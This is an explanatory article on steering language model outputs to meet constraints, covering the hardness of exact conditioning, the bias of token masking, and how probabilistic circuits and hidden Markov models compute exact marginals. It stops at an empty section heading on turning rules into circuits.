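# Steering generative models with probabilistic circuits, and the limits of exact conditioning

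## Why is it hard to make a generative model meet a condition?

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible output of some kind, such as every text up to a certain length or every image of a certain size. Large language models are generative models of text. Their users often need output that meets a condition, such as a reply in valid JSON (a data format that other programs can read), a sentence containing three particular keywords, or a story with a prescribed last line. Drawing a sample from the model takes little computation, but no known algorithm can, in general, efficiently draw only samples that meet a condition while keeping the relative probabilities the model gives them. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no such algorithm exists.

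One line of research gets around this difficulty by using a second, simpler model called a probabilistic circuit, which is a graph of sums, products and simple input distributions. If the graph has the right structure, a computer can calculate the probability of any part of an output exactly, in time proportional to the circuit's size. Researchers train a circuit to imitate the large model, then steer the large model's output using probabilities that the circuit can compute and the large model cannot.

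### Tokens, marginals and conditioning

Most language models are autoregressive. They produce a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and they draw each token from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text x = x₁ … xₙ is the product of the probabilities at the separate steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

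The network computes every factor on the right directly, so the probability of a complete text is easy to obtain. The probability of an opening is also easy to obtain, since it needs only the first few factors. It is harder to compute the probability that the fifth token is "rain", whatever the rest of the text may be, because this requires a sum over every possible choice of the first four tokens. Such a probability is called a marginal, which is the probability of part of an output, summed over everything left unspecified.

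Conditioning means restricting a distribution to the outputs that meet a condition and rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to one. A fair die conditioned on an even result shows 2, 4 and 6 with probability 1/3 each. For a text the formula is

p(x | condition) = p(x) / p(condition) if x meets the condition, and 0 otherwise,

where p(condition) is the total probability of all texts that meet it. Why aim for this distribution in particular? Plenty of others obey the rule too, including that of a program which prints the same valid sentence every time. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give the usual answer. Among all distributions that never break the rule, the conditional one lies closest to the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions that is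 zero when they coincide. Conditioning keeps the model's relative preferences among valid texts and changes nothing else.

### The rule for a single step

An autoregressive model works token by token, so the target has to take the same form. Suppose the model has already produced a prefix, and let v be a candidate for the next token. Bayes' rule gives

p(v | prefix, condition) = p(v | prefix) · p(condition | prefix, v) / p(condition | prefix)

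The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the lookahead probability, the chance that the finished text will meet the condition if the next token is v and the model generates the rest without constraint. The denominator is the same for every token, so a program can leave it out, multiply the two factors for each token in the vocabulary, and rescale the products to sum to one.

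Applying this rule at every step reproduces the target exactly. When the step probabilities are multiplied together, each later denominator cancels the lookahead probability from the step before, leaving only p(condition) in the denominator. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) derive the same ratio in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* and prove that no other step-by-step rule yields the target.

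A two-step example shows how much the lookahead term can matter. A model generates *a* as the first token with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. The rule is that the second token must be *c*, which follows *a* with probability 0.01 and *b* with probability 0.5. Multiplying each first token's probability by the probability that *c* follows it gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for *a* and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for *b*. Dividing 0.009 by the sum, 0.059, shows that *a* comes first in about 15% of the texts that satisfy the rule. Most of them begin with *b* because *c* so rarely follows *a*.

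### Why the lookahead probability is out of reach

In the example the lookahead probability was a single number in the model. In general it is a sum:

p(condition | prefix) = the sum of p(continuation | prefix) over all continuations that make the text meet the condition

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which requires a sum over every sequence with that ending. The number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the text. GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

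A long sum can still be easy to compute if it has structure. In a first-order Markov model, where each token depends only on the one before it, all histories that end in the same token share the same future. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of the text and store one lookahead probability for each token and position, instead of one for each history. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) use this kind of structure to separate easy cases from hard ones. If a bounded state summarises everything about the past that bears on the future, exact conditioning on many rules is tractable, meaning it takes time polynomial in the size of the model. A general autoregressive model has no such summary, because its next-token distribution may differ for every prefix. Conditions on the opening of a text are still easy, because the model can start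 from that opening. Filling a gap between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending is hard, because the ending is a condition on the future.

Could some cleverer algorithm find the sum without any such structure? A short construction shows why this is unlikely. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, and build an autoregressive model that first emits n fair random bits, one per variable. It then emits a final token: "yes" if the bits satisfy the formula and "no" if they do not. Every next-token probability in this model is cheap to compute. The bits have probability 1/2, and checking one assignment against a formula is quick. But all 2ⁿ assignments are equally likely, so

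p(last token is "yes") = (number of assignments that satisfy the formula) / 2ⁿ

The formula "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" is true for five of the eight possible assignments, so the marginal probability that it is true is 5/8. Four of those five assignments set x₁ to true, so a sampler conditioned on the formula being true must set the first bit to true 80% of the time. Computing that percentage requires counting solutions, which is easy by hand with three variables, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments.

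An efficient algorithm for computing this marginal for every such model could also count the solutions of any formula. That problem is #P-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, and would also prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Pachet and Roy prove their theorem with a close variant, in which the text stops right after the bits if they satisfy the formula and continues for one more token if they do not, so the hard quantity is the probability that the text has a certain exact length. In both versions the rule is easy to state and check, and the difficulty comes entirely from the model.

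Approximating the marginal is also hard. The marginal is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee an answer within even a factor of a thousand unless P = NP. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) states more generally that such probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate. Training cannot always remove the difficulty either. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, then for some efficient autoregressive model and some efficiently checkable rule, no efficient autoregressive model exactly matches the conditional distribution. In their proof, the model writes out a hard problem followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts only correct solutions.

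These are worst-case results, and a model trained on ordinary text has no arbitrary formula built into it. The lookahead probability may be easy to estimate for a particular model and rule. If half of all drafts meet the condition, for example, a few hundred drafts will show it. Pachet and Roy connect their theorem to a familiar failing of language models, which may miss a requested syllable count by one. The theorem is compatible with that failing but does not explain it, since a model can miscount syllables for much simpler reasons. On the usual assumptions, the hardness results do rule out an efficient general procedure for conditioning any autoregressive model exactly on any simple rule.

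### Ways round the problem

The easiest approach is to state the condition in the prompt or fine-tune the model on examples that meet it, but neither guarantees that the output will meet the condition. The last layer of a language model assigns every token a probability above zero, so ordinary fine-tuning can make a forbidden word rare but cannot rule it out, as Kim and colleagues point out. They also found that prompting tends to produce less varied text than sampling from the conditional distribution would.

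Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the model, checks each one, and keeps those that meet the condition. The texts it keeps follow the conditional distribution exactly, but each one takes 1 / p(condition) drafts on average. That is about 17 drafts in the example with a, b and c, and a million for a rule that one text in a million meets. Kim and colleagues first train the model toward the target and then reject whatever still fails. Their method wastes far fewer drafts and every output obeys the rule, but the outputs no longer follow the conditional distribution exactly.

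#### Masking

Masking is the usual method. At each step, a program finds the tokens that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest without changing their relative probabilities. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) made this fast for rules written as regular expressions, and they implemented it in the Outlines software library. They turn the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a text symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. They then list in advance the tokens that the machine can read from each state. During generation, finding the permitted tokens takes one table lookup per step, whereas earlier tools searched the whole vocabulary.

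*XGrammar* (2024) speeds up masking for context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets, and reports speedups of up to 100 times over earlier engines. Its successor, *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), handles AI agents that choose among dozens or hundreds of tools, each with its own format. It adds almost no delay, and the widely used serving systems SGLang and vLLM have incorporated it.

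Masking follows the exact step rule, except that it replaces every lookahead probability above zero with one. In the two-step example, c can follow both a and b, so the mask forbids neither, and a keeps its 90% probability. The mask then forces the second token to be c. All the outputs are valid, but "ac" turns up about six times as often as it should. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using binary strings of length five in which any string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. If the model is uniform, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all runs start with 0 and the mask then forces every remaining token to be 0.

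With real text, the bias can produce nonsense. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". Almost any word leaves that ending possible later, so the mask has almost no effect until the end. Guidance, a masking tool, attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment of text.

The size of the bias depends on the grammar. Özgü and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 grammars for small logical expressions and measured the KL divergence between the conditional distribution and the masked one. It ranged from 0.006, which is negligible, to 0.522. The step rule explains this spread, since masking is exact whenever all permitted tokens have the same lookahead probability and adds little bias when those probabilities are nearly equal. A JSON mask therefore has little effect on a model that would have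 produced valid JSON anyway. The bias is large when the model's most probable openings seldom lead to a valid ending.

Masking can also fail to produce valid text. An opening brace is always allowed in JSON if there is unlimited room to close it later, so a model may keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested function calls with a limit of 128 tokens. Even when masking was part of a more elaborate sampler, only 95.3% to 99.2% of the outputs satisfied the format. A mask that also accounts for the number of tokens left raised this to 100%, but it still treats every possible ending alike, however improbable.

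Some methods keep the mask and try to correct the distribution. One of them, ASAp, records the dead ends that earlier samples reached and lowers its estimates of the lookahead probability to match. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can take thousands of samples before it starts to converge to the right distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and uses reinforcement learning to train the model on the finished, masked outputs. It aims to produce better valid outputs and no longer tries to match the original model's distribution.

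#### Estimating the future

Another group of methods trains a network to estimate the lookahead probability. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) labels finished texts by whether they have the desired property and trains a classifier to predict that label from every prefix. During generation, it multiplies the classifier's estimate into the next-token probabilities, as the step rule prescribes. Yang and Klein tested the method on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, where GPT-2 had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. The classifier raised the success rate from 0 to 44%, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model, but more than half the attempts still failed. Yang and Klein say that their method cannot guarantee the property, because the estimates are approximate and they consider only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

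Meng and colleagues train a similar network, NADO, on samples from the language model itself, so its estimates apply to the model being steered. They show that if every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, the KL divergence from the target stays below (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens. For 20 tokens and errors of up to 10%, this bound is about 4, which is weak. It falls to 2 ln δ, or about 0.19, if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the estimate for each prefix equals the average of the estimates for its one-token extensions, weighted by the model's probabilities. Training encourages this consistency but does not enforce it. Both FUDGE and NADO must be retrained for each new kind of condition.

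A classifier can work with a mask. Özgü and colleagues use the mask to guarantee validity and train a small model to estimate how likely the text is to end up valid, given the state of the grammar checker and the candidate token. Fitting the model takes 1,000 unconstrained samples and at most five minutes per grammar. On their 14 grammars, the method cut the average divergence from the target to less than a quarter of that of masking alone, at about the same speed. Results on four database queries were less uniform, and plain masking stayed closer to the target on one of them. The method suits a grammar that many requests share, since a rule that changes with every request would need a new fit each time.

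Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses a set of partial texts, called particles, instead of a trained estimate. It repeatedly reweights and resamples them, duplicating promising ones and discarding poor ones. As the number of particles grows, the output converges to the conditional distribution. With the few particles that are practical to run, it may still be far off, and each additional particle requires more computation from the language model.

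Tractable models can compute the sum over continuations exactly for many rules. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) trained a hidden Markov model, a sequence model in which a hidden state changes at each step and emits a token, on samples from GPT-2. Hidden Markov models are a special case of probabilistic circuits, and their bounded state makes the exact sum possible. The method combines the lookahead probability from the hidden Markov model with the next-token probability from GPT-2. Training doesn't involve any rule, so the same trained model can be used with new rules. A text that cannot satisfy the rule gets probability zero. The lookahead probability is exact for the hidden Markov model, but its accuracy for GPT-2 depends on how well the simpler model imitates it. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*,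 Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) note that tractable models are fundamentally less expressive than neural ones, so the imitation always falls short to some degree.

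## How does a probabilistic circuit compute exact marginals and conditionals?

The lookahead probability is a sum with exponentially many terms, but a sum of that size can still be computed in a few steps. For example, multiplying out (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂) … (a₃₀ + b₃₀) produces about a billion terms, but evaluating it with the brackets in place takes only 30 additions and 29 multiplications. For most models, finding a marginal means searching for a way to rearrange a huge sum into a small number of additions and multiplications, and often none exists. *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2011) proposed learning a generative model that has the rearranged form from the start. A probabilistic circuit is a model of this kind.

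### Inputs, products and sums

A circuit is a graph without cycles in which every node computes a number. An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, such as a table of token probabilities. Given a value of the variable, it outputs that value's probability. A product node multiplies the outputs of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A sum node computes a weighted sum of its children's outputs, using fixed, nonnegative weights. The last node, the root, outputs the probability of a complete state, which assigns a value to every variable. The scope of a node is the set of variables its output depends on, and the size of a circuit is its number of edges.

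A product node treats its children as independent, and a sum node mixes its children's distributions. If a sum node's weights add up to one, we can sample from it by picking a child with probability equal to its weight, then drawing from that child's distribution. The choice of child is a hidden variable because the output does not record it.

A circuit over two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, is enough to show all of this. Its root is a sum node that mixes two product nodes, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.4. Under A, X₁ equals 1 with probability 0.9 and X₂ equals 1 with probability 0.2. Under B, the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. To find the probability that both variables equal 1, a program computes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 at A and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at B. The root then gives 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.192. The same steps give the other three states:

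| X₁ | X₂ | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.432 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.132 |

X₁ and X₂ are dependent in the circuit as a whole, even though they are independent within A and within B. X₁ equals 1 with probability 0.66 and X₂ with probability 0.40. If they were independent, both would equal 1 with probability 0.264, instead of the circuit's 0.192. The dependence comes from the sum node, because learning the value of X₂ changes the odds that it came from A rather than B. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, points out that a mixture with enough components can approximate any probability density, even if the variables are fully independent within each component.

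Circuits have many layers because a single mixture may need an enormous number of components. Ten copies of the small circuit, each over its own pair of variables and all joined by one product node, have 70 edges in total. Written as a single mixture, the same distribution has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 components, each a product of 20 inputs. A node can also feed several others, so a program computes its output once and reuses it.

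### Pushing a sum down to the inputs

Two restrictions on the graph guarantee that marginals are easy to compute. A circuit is smooth if the children of each sum node all have the same scope. It is decomposable if no two children of a product node share a variable. The two-variable circuit is both smooth and decomposable.

Suppose some variables have observed values e and the others have unknown values z. The marginal is the sum of p(e, z) over every possible z. To compute it, a program sets each input node over an unobserved variable to output 1 and then evaluates the circuit. Every node then outputs its own marginal, which is its ordinary output summed over all values of the unobserved variables in its scope. The proof works up from the inputs to the root.

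An input node over an unobserved variable outputs 1, because the probabilities of all the variable's values add up to 1. If the variable is observed, the node outputs the probability of the observed value, with no sum needed.

Next, take a sum node with children N₁ and N₂ and weights w₁ and w₂. Addition can be done in any order, so

Σ_z [w₁N₁(e, z) + w₂N₂(e, z)] = w₁ Σ_z N₁(e, z) + w₂ Σ_z N₂(e, z)

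Smoothness ensures that both children depend on the same unobserved variables. Each sum on the right is therefore the marginal that the child has already computed, and the node only has to add these marginals using its usual weights.

For a product node, decomposability splits the unobserved variables into a group z₁ that only N₁ depends on and a group z₂ that only N₂ depends on. The observed values split in the same way, into e₁ and e₂. As z₁ varies, N₂ stays constant and can move outside the sum:

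Σ_{z₁, z₂} N₁(e₁, z₁) · N₂(e₂, z₂) = [Σ_{z₁} N₁(e₁, z₁)] · [Σ_{z₂} N₂(e₂, z₂)]

Most of the saving comes from this step. With ten unobserved binary variables in each group, the left side has 1,048,576 terms, while the right side multiplies two sums of 1,024 terms each. The children have already computed those smaller sums by splitting them further. Applying the same argument to each node in turn, up to the root, shows that the root outputs the circuit's marginal. The computation uses each edge once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit, whichever variables are unobserved.

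In the example, computing P(X₂ = 1) takes one such pass. The two inputs over X₁ output 1, so A outputs 1 × 0.2 and B outputs 1 × 0.7. The root outputs 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, which matches the sum of the first and third rows of the table.

An input node can also output the total probability of a set of values, so one pass can find the probability that the fourth token of a text is a digit and the ninth is a full stop. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020) includes such queries in its definition of a marginal. One pass cannot directly find the probability that the word "park" appears somewhere in the text, because that condition links the positions. Conditions of that kind require multiplying the circuit by a second circuit that represents the condition.

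"Exact" means exact up to rounding. The probability of a long text is often too small for a computer's usual number format. PyJuice, the software library from *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024), therefore stores logarithms of probabilities, so a product node adds its inputs instead of multiplying them.

### Conditioning and sampling

A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, so computing it takes two passes through the circuit. In the example, the first pass gives P(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1) = 0.192 and the second gives P(X₂ = 1) = 0.40. Their ratio, P(X₁ = 1 | X₂ = 1), is 0.48. Without conditioning on X₂, P(X₁ = 1) is 0.66.

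A program often needs many conditional probabilities at once, such as one for each possible value of each unobserved variable. Poon and Domingos get them all from one pass up the circuit and one pass down. The downward pass computes how much the root's output would change with each input, using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks. With X₂ = 1 observed, the downward pass gives 0.192 for X₁ = 1 and 0.208 for X₁ = 0. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives the conditional probabilities 0.48 and 0.52.

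It is also possible to build a new circuit that represents the whole conditional distribution. Peharz derives it by the same node-by-node reasoning as the marginal. The conditional distribution of a product node is the product of its children's conditional distributions. A sum node remains a mixture, but its weights change. If child i has weight wᵢ and assigns probability Nᵢ(e) to the observed values, its new weight is

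wᵢ · Nᵢ(e) / Σⱼ wⱼ · Nⱼ(e)

This is Bayes' rule applied to the hidden choice at the sum node. It shifts weight toward the children that assigned higher probability to the observed values. When X₂ = 1, the weight of A falls from 0.6 to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, and the weight of B rises from 0.4 to 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. The new mixture gives X₁ = 1 a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, as before. The graph does not change, and a single pass computes all the numbers needed for the new weights.

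To sample from the conditional distribution, a program starts at the root and moves toward the inputs. At a sum node it picks one child at random, using the new weights. At a product node it follows every child. At an input node it draws a value for the variable, unless the variable is observed. Decomposability ensures that no variable is drawn twice, and smoothness ensures that none is missed. In the example, the program goes to A with probability 0.3 or to B with probability 0.7, then draws X₁ from the chosen component.

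Every sample agrees with the observations, so the program discards nothing. Rejection sampling would discard 60% of its samples in this example, whereas sampling from the circuit takes the same amount of computation however improbable the observations are. If the program fixed X₂ = 1 but still chose between A and B with the old weights, it would make the same mistake as masking in a language model and produce X₁ = 1 in 66% of samples instead of the correct 48%.

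### What goes wrong without the two properties

Suppose the product node A had two inputs over X₁ and none over X₂. The first gives X₁ = 1 a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.2. The node's output is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 when X₁ = 1 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 when X₁ = 0, so the true total is 0.26. The marginal pass sets both inputs to 1 and returns 1, which is too high because it also counts the impossible combinations in which X₁ is 1 in one input and 0 in the other.

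Without decomposability, the correct total can be as hard to compute as the marginals of a general autoregressive model. Choi and colleagues show this with logical formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂". Each clause becomes a sum node, and a product node multiplies the clauses together. The circuit is small and quick to evaluate for one assignment. Its output is zero if any clause is false, and otherwise 2ᵐ, where m is the number of clauses in which both variables are true. Adding up the outputs for all assignments is a #P-hard counting problem. A variable may occur in many clauses, so the product node is not decomposable and the sum cannot be split between its children.

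Dropping smoothness makes the result too low. If we delete the X₂ input from A in the original circuit, A depends only on X₁ and contributes the same amount whether X₂ is 0 or 1. Its contributions to the four states therefore add up to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. With 0.4 from B, the true total is 1.6, but the marginal pass gives 1 because A has no X₂ input to sum over.

A lack of smoothness is much easier to repair. Multiplying A by a new input that outputs 1 for either value of X₂ leaves the probability of every complete state unchanged. In a marginal pass that sums out X₂, the new input outputs 2, which makes the total correct. Choi and colleagues show that adding such inputs makes any decomposable circuit over discrete variables smooth, with at most a quadratic increase in size. Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property" for this reason and treats decomposability as the important restriction.

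Poon and Domingos give a small circuit that is neither smooth nor decomposable but still computes every marginal correctly, because an overcount in one part exactly cancels an undercount in another. This cancellation depends on the weights. Choi and colleagues prove that if a graph gives correct marginals in a single pass for every choice of weights and input distributions, then it must be smooth and decomposable. The theorem covers only this one-pass method, so a different algorithm might still handle a particular circuit that lacks the two properties.

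Under these restrictions, some distributions that other models can represent compactly would need an exponentially large circuit. Inference takes time proportional to the circuit's size, so it is practical only when the circuit is small enough.

### A hidden Markov model as a circuit

Zhang, Dang and colleagues steered GPT-2 with a hidden Markov model (HMM), one of the oldest models with this structure. An HMM samples a first hidden state and emits a token from that state's distribution. It then samples the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current one, and emits the next token. With h states, hⁿ paths could have produced a given text of n tokens, and the text's probability is a sum over all of them.

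The forward algorithm, the standard way of computing this sum, works from left to right. Let F_t(j) be the probability that the model emits the first t tokens and is in state j when it emits the last of them. Then

F₁(j) = start(j) · emitⱼ(x₁)

F_t(j) = emitⱼ(x_t) · Σᵢ move(i → j) · F_{t−1}(i)

p(x₁ … xₙ) = Σⱼ Fₙ(j)

Here start(j) is the probability of starting in state j, move(i → j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and emitⱼ(x_t) is the probability that state j emits the token x_t.

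These equations describe a circuit, and running the forward algorithm is the same computation as evaluating that circuit. Each emitⱼ(x_t) is an input node over the token at position t. The sum over i is a sum node whose weights are the probabilities of moving into state j. The multiplication by emitⱼ(x_t) is a product node, and the last line is the root. The weights at a sum node need not add up to one here, but the marginalization proof doesn't require them to.

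The circuit is decomposable because each product node joins an input over token t to a sum node over tokens 1 to t − 1. It is smooth because all the children of that sum node cover tokens 1 to t − 1. The circuit avoids repeated computation because each F_{t−1}(i) feeds h sum nodes but needs to be computed only once. For 128 tokens and 1,000 states, there are 10³⁸⁴ paths, but the circuit has only about 128 million edges between states.

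Since the HMM is a smooth and decomposable circuit, one pass gives the probability of "rain" at any given position. Take two states, A and B, with starting probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A emits "rain" with probability 0.2, and B emits it with probability 0.7. From A, the model stays in A with probability 0.8. From B, it moves to A or stays in B with probability 0.5 each. To find the probability that the third token is "rain", a program sets the inputs for the first two tokens to 1:

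- At the first token, the values for A and B are 0.6 and 0.4.
- At the second token, they are 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32.
- Moving once more gives 0.704 and 0.296, and the inputs for "rain" then give 0.704 × 0.2 + 0.296 × 0.7 = 0.348.

If the first token is also known to be "rain", the first pair of values becomes 0.12 and 0.28, and the same steps end at 0.1446. Dividing by 0.40, the probability that the first token is "rain", gives a conditional probability of about 0.36. The first "rain" makes state B more likely, and some of that effect remains two tokens later.

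Unrolling the HMM from the other end gives the backward algorithm, whose nodes hold the probability of the remaining tokens given the current state. This direction is more useful for steering because a prefix affects the future only through the probabilities it gives to the hidden states, so one number per state and position covers every possible prefix. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, likewise write the HMM's next-token prediction as a mixture of fixed token distributions, one per state, weighted by the probability of each state given the prefix.

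Every product in the forward circuit splits the variables in the same order, separating the last token from the earlier ones. This is an example of structured decomposability, in which all of a circuit's products follow one fixed tree. Ordinary decomposability also allows one part of a circuit to split four variables into {1, 2} and {3, 4} while another splits them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Computing marginals does not require a fixed tree, but multiplying two circuits efficiently generally does. The HMM's fixed order makes it possible to combine the model with rules about sequences.

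Large circuits can still require a lot of computation. The biggest HMM in the speed tests by Liu and colleagues had 388,000 nodes and 1.17 billion edges. On a single consumer graphics card, PyJuice took about 40 seconds for one training pass over 60,000 samples, compared with more than an hour for Dynamax, an existing HMM library. Both libraries do work proportional to the number of edges. Much of PyJuice's speedup comes from processing the edges in blocks, so that the card doesn't have to fetch the same numbers from memory repeatedly.

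### Finding the most probable completion

Replacing every sum in the marginal pass with a maximum may not find the most probable joint assignment to the unobserved variables given the observed values. Maximisation works at a product node, because the children share no variables and a program can maximise each one separately, but it can fail at a sum node.

With the two weights in the example swapped, A has weight 0.4 and B has 0.6. The most probable state under A is X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0, which contributes 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. The most probable state under B is X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, which contributes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294, so the maximum pass returns this state. But A adds only 0.008 to it, for a total of 0.302, while B adds 0.054 to X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0, for a total of 0.342. The maximum pass returns the wrong state because it leaves out these smaller contributions.

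The pass did find the most probable combination of a state and a hidden choice. Poon and Domingos define their query this way, maximising over the hidden and visible variables together. In an HMM, the corresponding pass finds the most probable pair of a text and a path through the hidden states. A different text may still be more probable overall, because the probabilities of its many less probable paths add up.

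The maximum pass is correct if the circuit is deterministic. A sum node is deterministic if, for any complete state, at most one of its children has an output above zero. The example would be deterministic if A allowed only X₁ = 1 and B allowed only X₁ = 0. Every state would then get its whole probability from one component, so the sum at the root would equal the maximum. A program could find the best state for each component, compare their probabilities, and trace the more probable one back to the inputs.

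No efficient method is known for finding the most probable assignment in circuits in general. Choi and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for a mixture with one sum node and independent variables in each component. Such a mixture is a larger version of the two-variable example, and its marginals can be computed in one pass. The problem is also NP-hard for HMMs, because an HMM whose hidden state records both a component and a position can reproduce any such mixture. Sampling from an HMM under a condition is therefore much easier than finding its most probable text.

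A model can also be tractable for one query and intractable for another that looks easier. Choi and colleagues construct deterministic circuits that find the most probable state in one pass but whose marginals are #P-hard to compute. For this reason they never call a model tractable without naming a class of queries. They list properties that are sufficient for several kinds of query:

| Query | Sufficient properties of the circuit |
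|---|---|
| Marginals, conditionals, means and variances | Smooth and decomposable |
| Most probable completion | Decomposable and deterministic |
| Most probable values of some variables, with others summed out | Smooth and decomposable, with the values of the chosen variables alone leaving at most one child above zero at every sum node that covers any of them |
| Average value of one circuit's output under another's distribution | Both smooth and structured-decomposable, with the same tree |
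| KL divergence between two circuits | Both smooth, deterministic and structured-decomposable, with the same tree |

All of these also require input distributions that can answer the same query. The step rule for steering a language model uses the probability of meeting a condition, which is a sum rather than a maximum. A circuit used for steering therefore does not need to be deterministic, and HMMs generally are not.

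### Where circuits came from

Circuits began as a way to speed up calculations in existing models. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. In *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Darwiche (2003) wrote such a network as a polynomial with one term for each complete state. The polynomial is exponentially long, but a compact arithmetic circuit can compute it if the network has suitable structure. Evaluating and differentiating the circuit answers queries in time proportional to the circuit's size. The original arithmetic circuits were smooth, decomposable and deterministic.

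Poon and Domingos learned their sum-product networks from data instead of compiling them from an existing model. They also dropped determinism, so a sum node could be any mixture. They called smoothness "completeness" and replaced decomposability with a looser condition, consistency. A product node over binary variables is consistent if no variable appears as true under one child and as false under another.

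Peharz concluded in earlier work that requiring only consistency in place of decomposability adds little, because any smooth and consistent circuit can be made decomposable with an increase in size of at most a factor proportional to the number of variables. Allowing weights that do not add up to one adds nothing, since the same graph with normalised weights can represent the same distribution. Dropping determinism makes a large difference. In *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017), Arthur Choi and Darwiche prove an exponential gap in size between circuits with and without it.

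*Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014) introduced circuits that represent distributions over only the assignments that satisfy a given logical formula. Each weight is the conditional probability of a decision in a diagram of the formula, so an assignment that violates the formula always has probability zero. *Tractable Operations for Arithmetic Circuits of Probabilistic Models* (Shen, Choi and Darwiche, 2016) showed that two such diagrams can be multiplied in polynomial time, which is not true of arithmetic circuits in general.

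By 2020 the field had many models with different names and notations, including cutset networks, and-or search spaces and probabilistic decision graphs. That year, Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck brought them together under the name "probabilistic circuits". They described each model by its structural properties and worked out which queries each property makes tractable. Their manuscript is still a standard reference, although they describe it as incomplete and never formally published it. Darwiche's *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (2022) reviews the same shift from circuits as compiled objects to circuits that combine knowledge, reasoning and learning.

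Peharz now describes circuits as neural networks with a restricted graph. They run on the same hardware and train with the same gradient methods as other neural networks, but every node in a smooth and decomposable circuit with normalised weights is a probability distribution over its scope. Peharz says that circuits often compete well with intractable models, and that many researchers wrongly assume tractable models must perform worse. However, Zhao and colleagues report that circuits still predict text less well than Transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models.

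## How is a circuit conditioned on a logical rule?

To condition a circuit on a logical rule, a program represents the rule as a second circuit, multiplies the model's circuit by it, and rescales the result. Setting the values at the circuit's inputs is not enough for a rule such as "the phrase 'gets cold' must appear", because the rule does not fix the token at any particular position.

Let r(x) equal 1 if the output x obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. The conditional distribution is then

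p(x | rule) = p(x) · r(x) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p(x) · r(x)

The hard part is computing Z, the probability of the rule under the model. The program has to build a new circuit that outputs p(x) · r(x) and is smooth and decomposable, so that one pass through it gives Z. Joining the two circuits with a product node doesn't produce such a circuit, because both depend on the same variables and the new node would not be decomposable.

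### Turning a rule into a circuit

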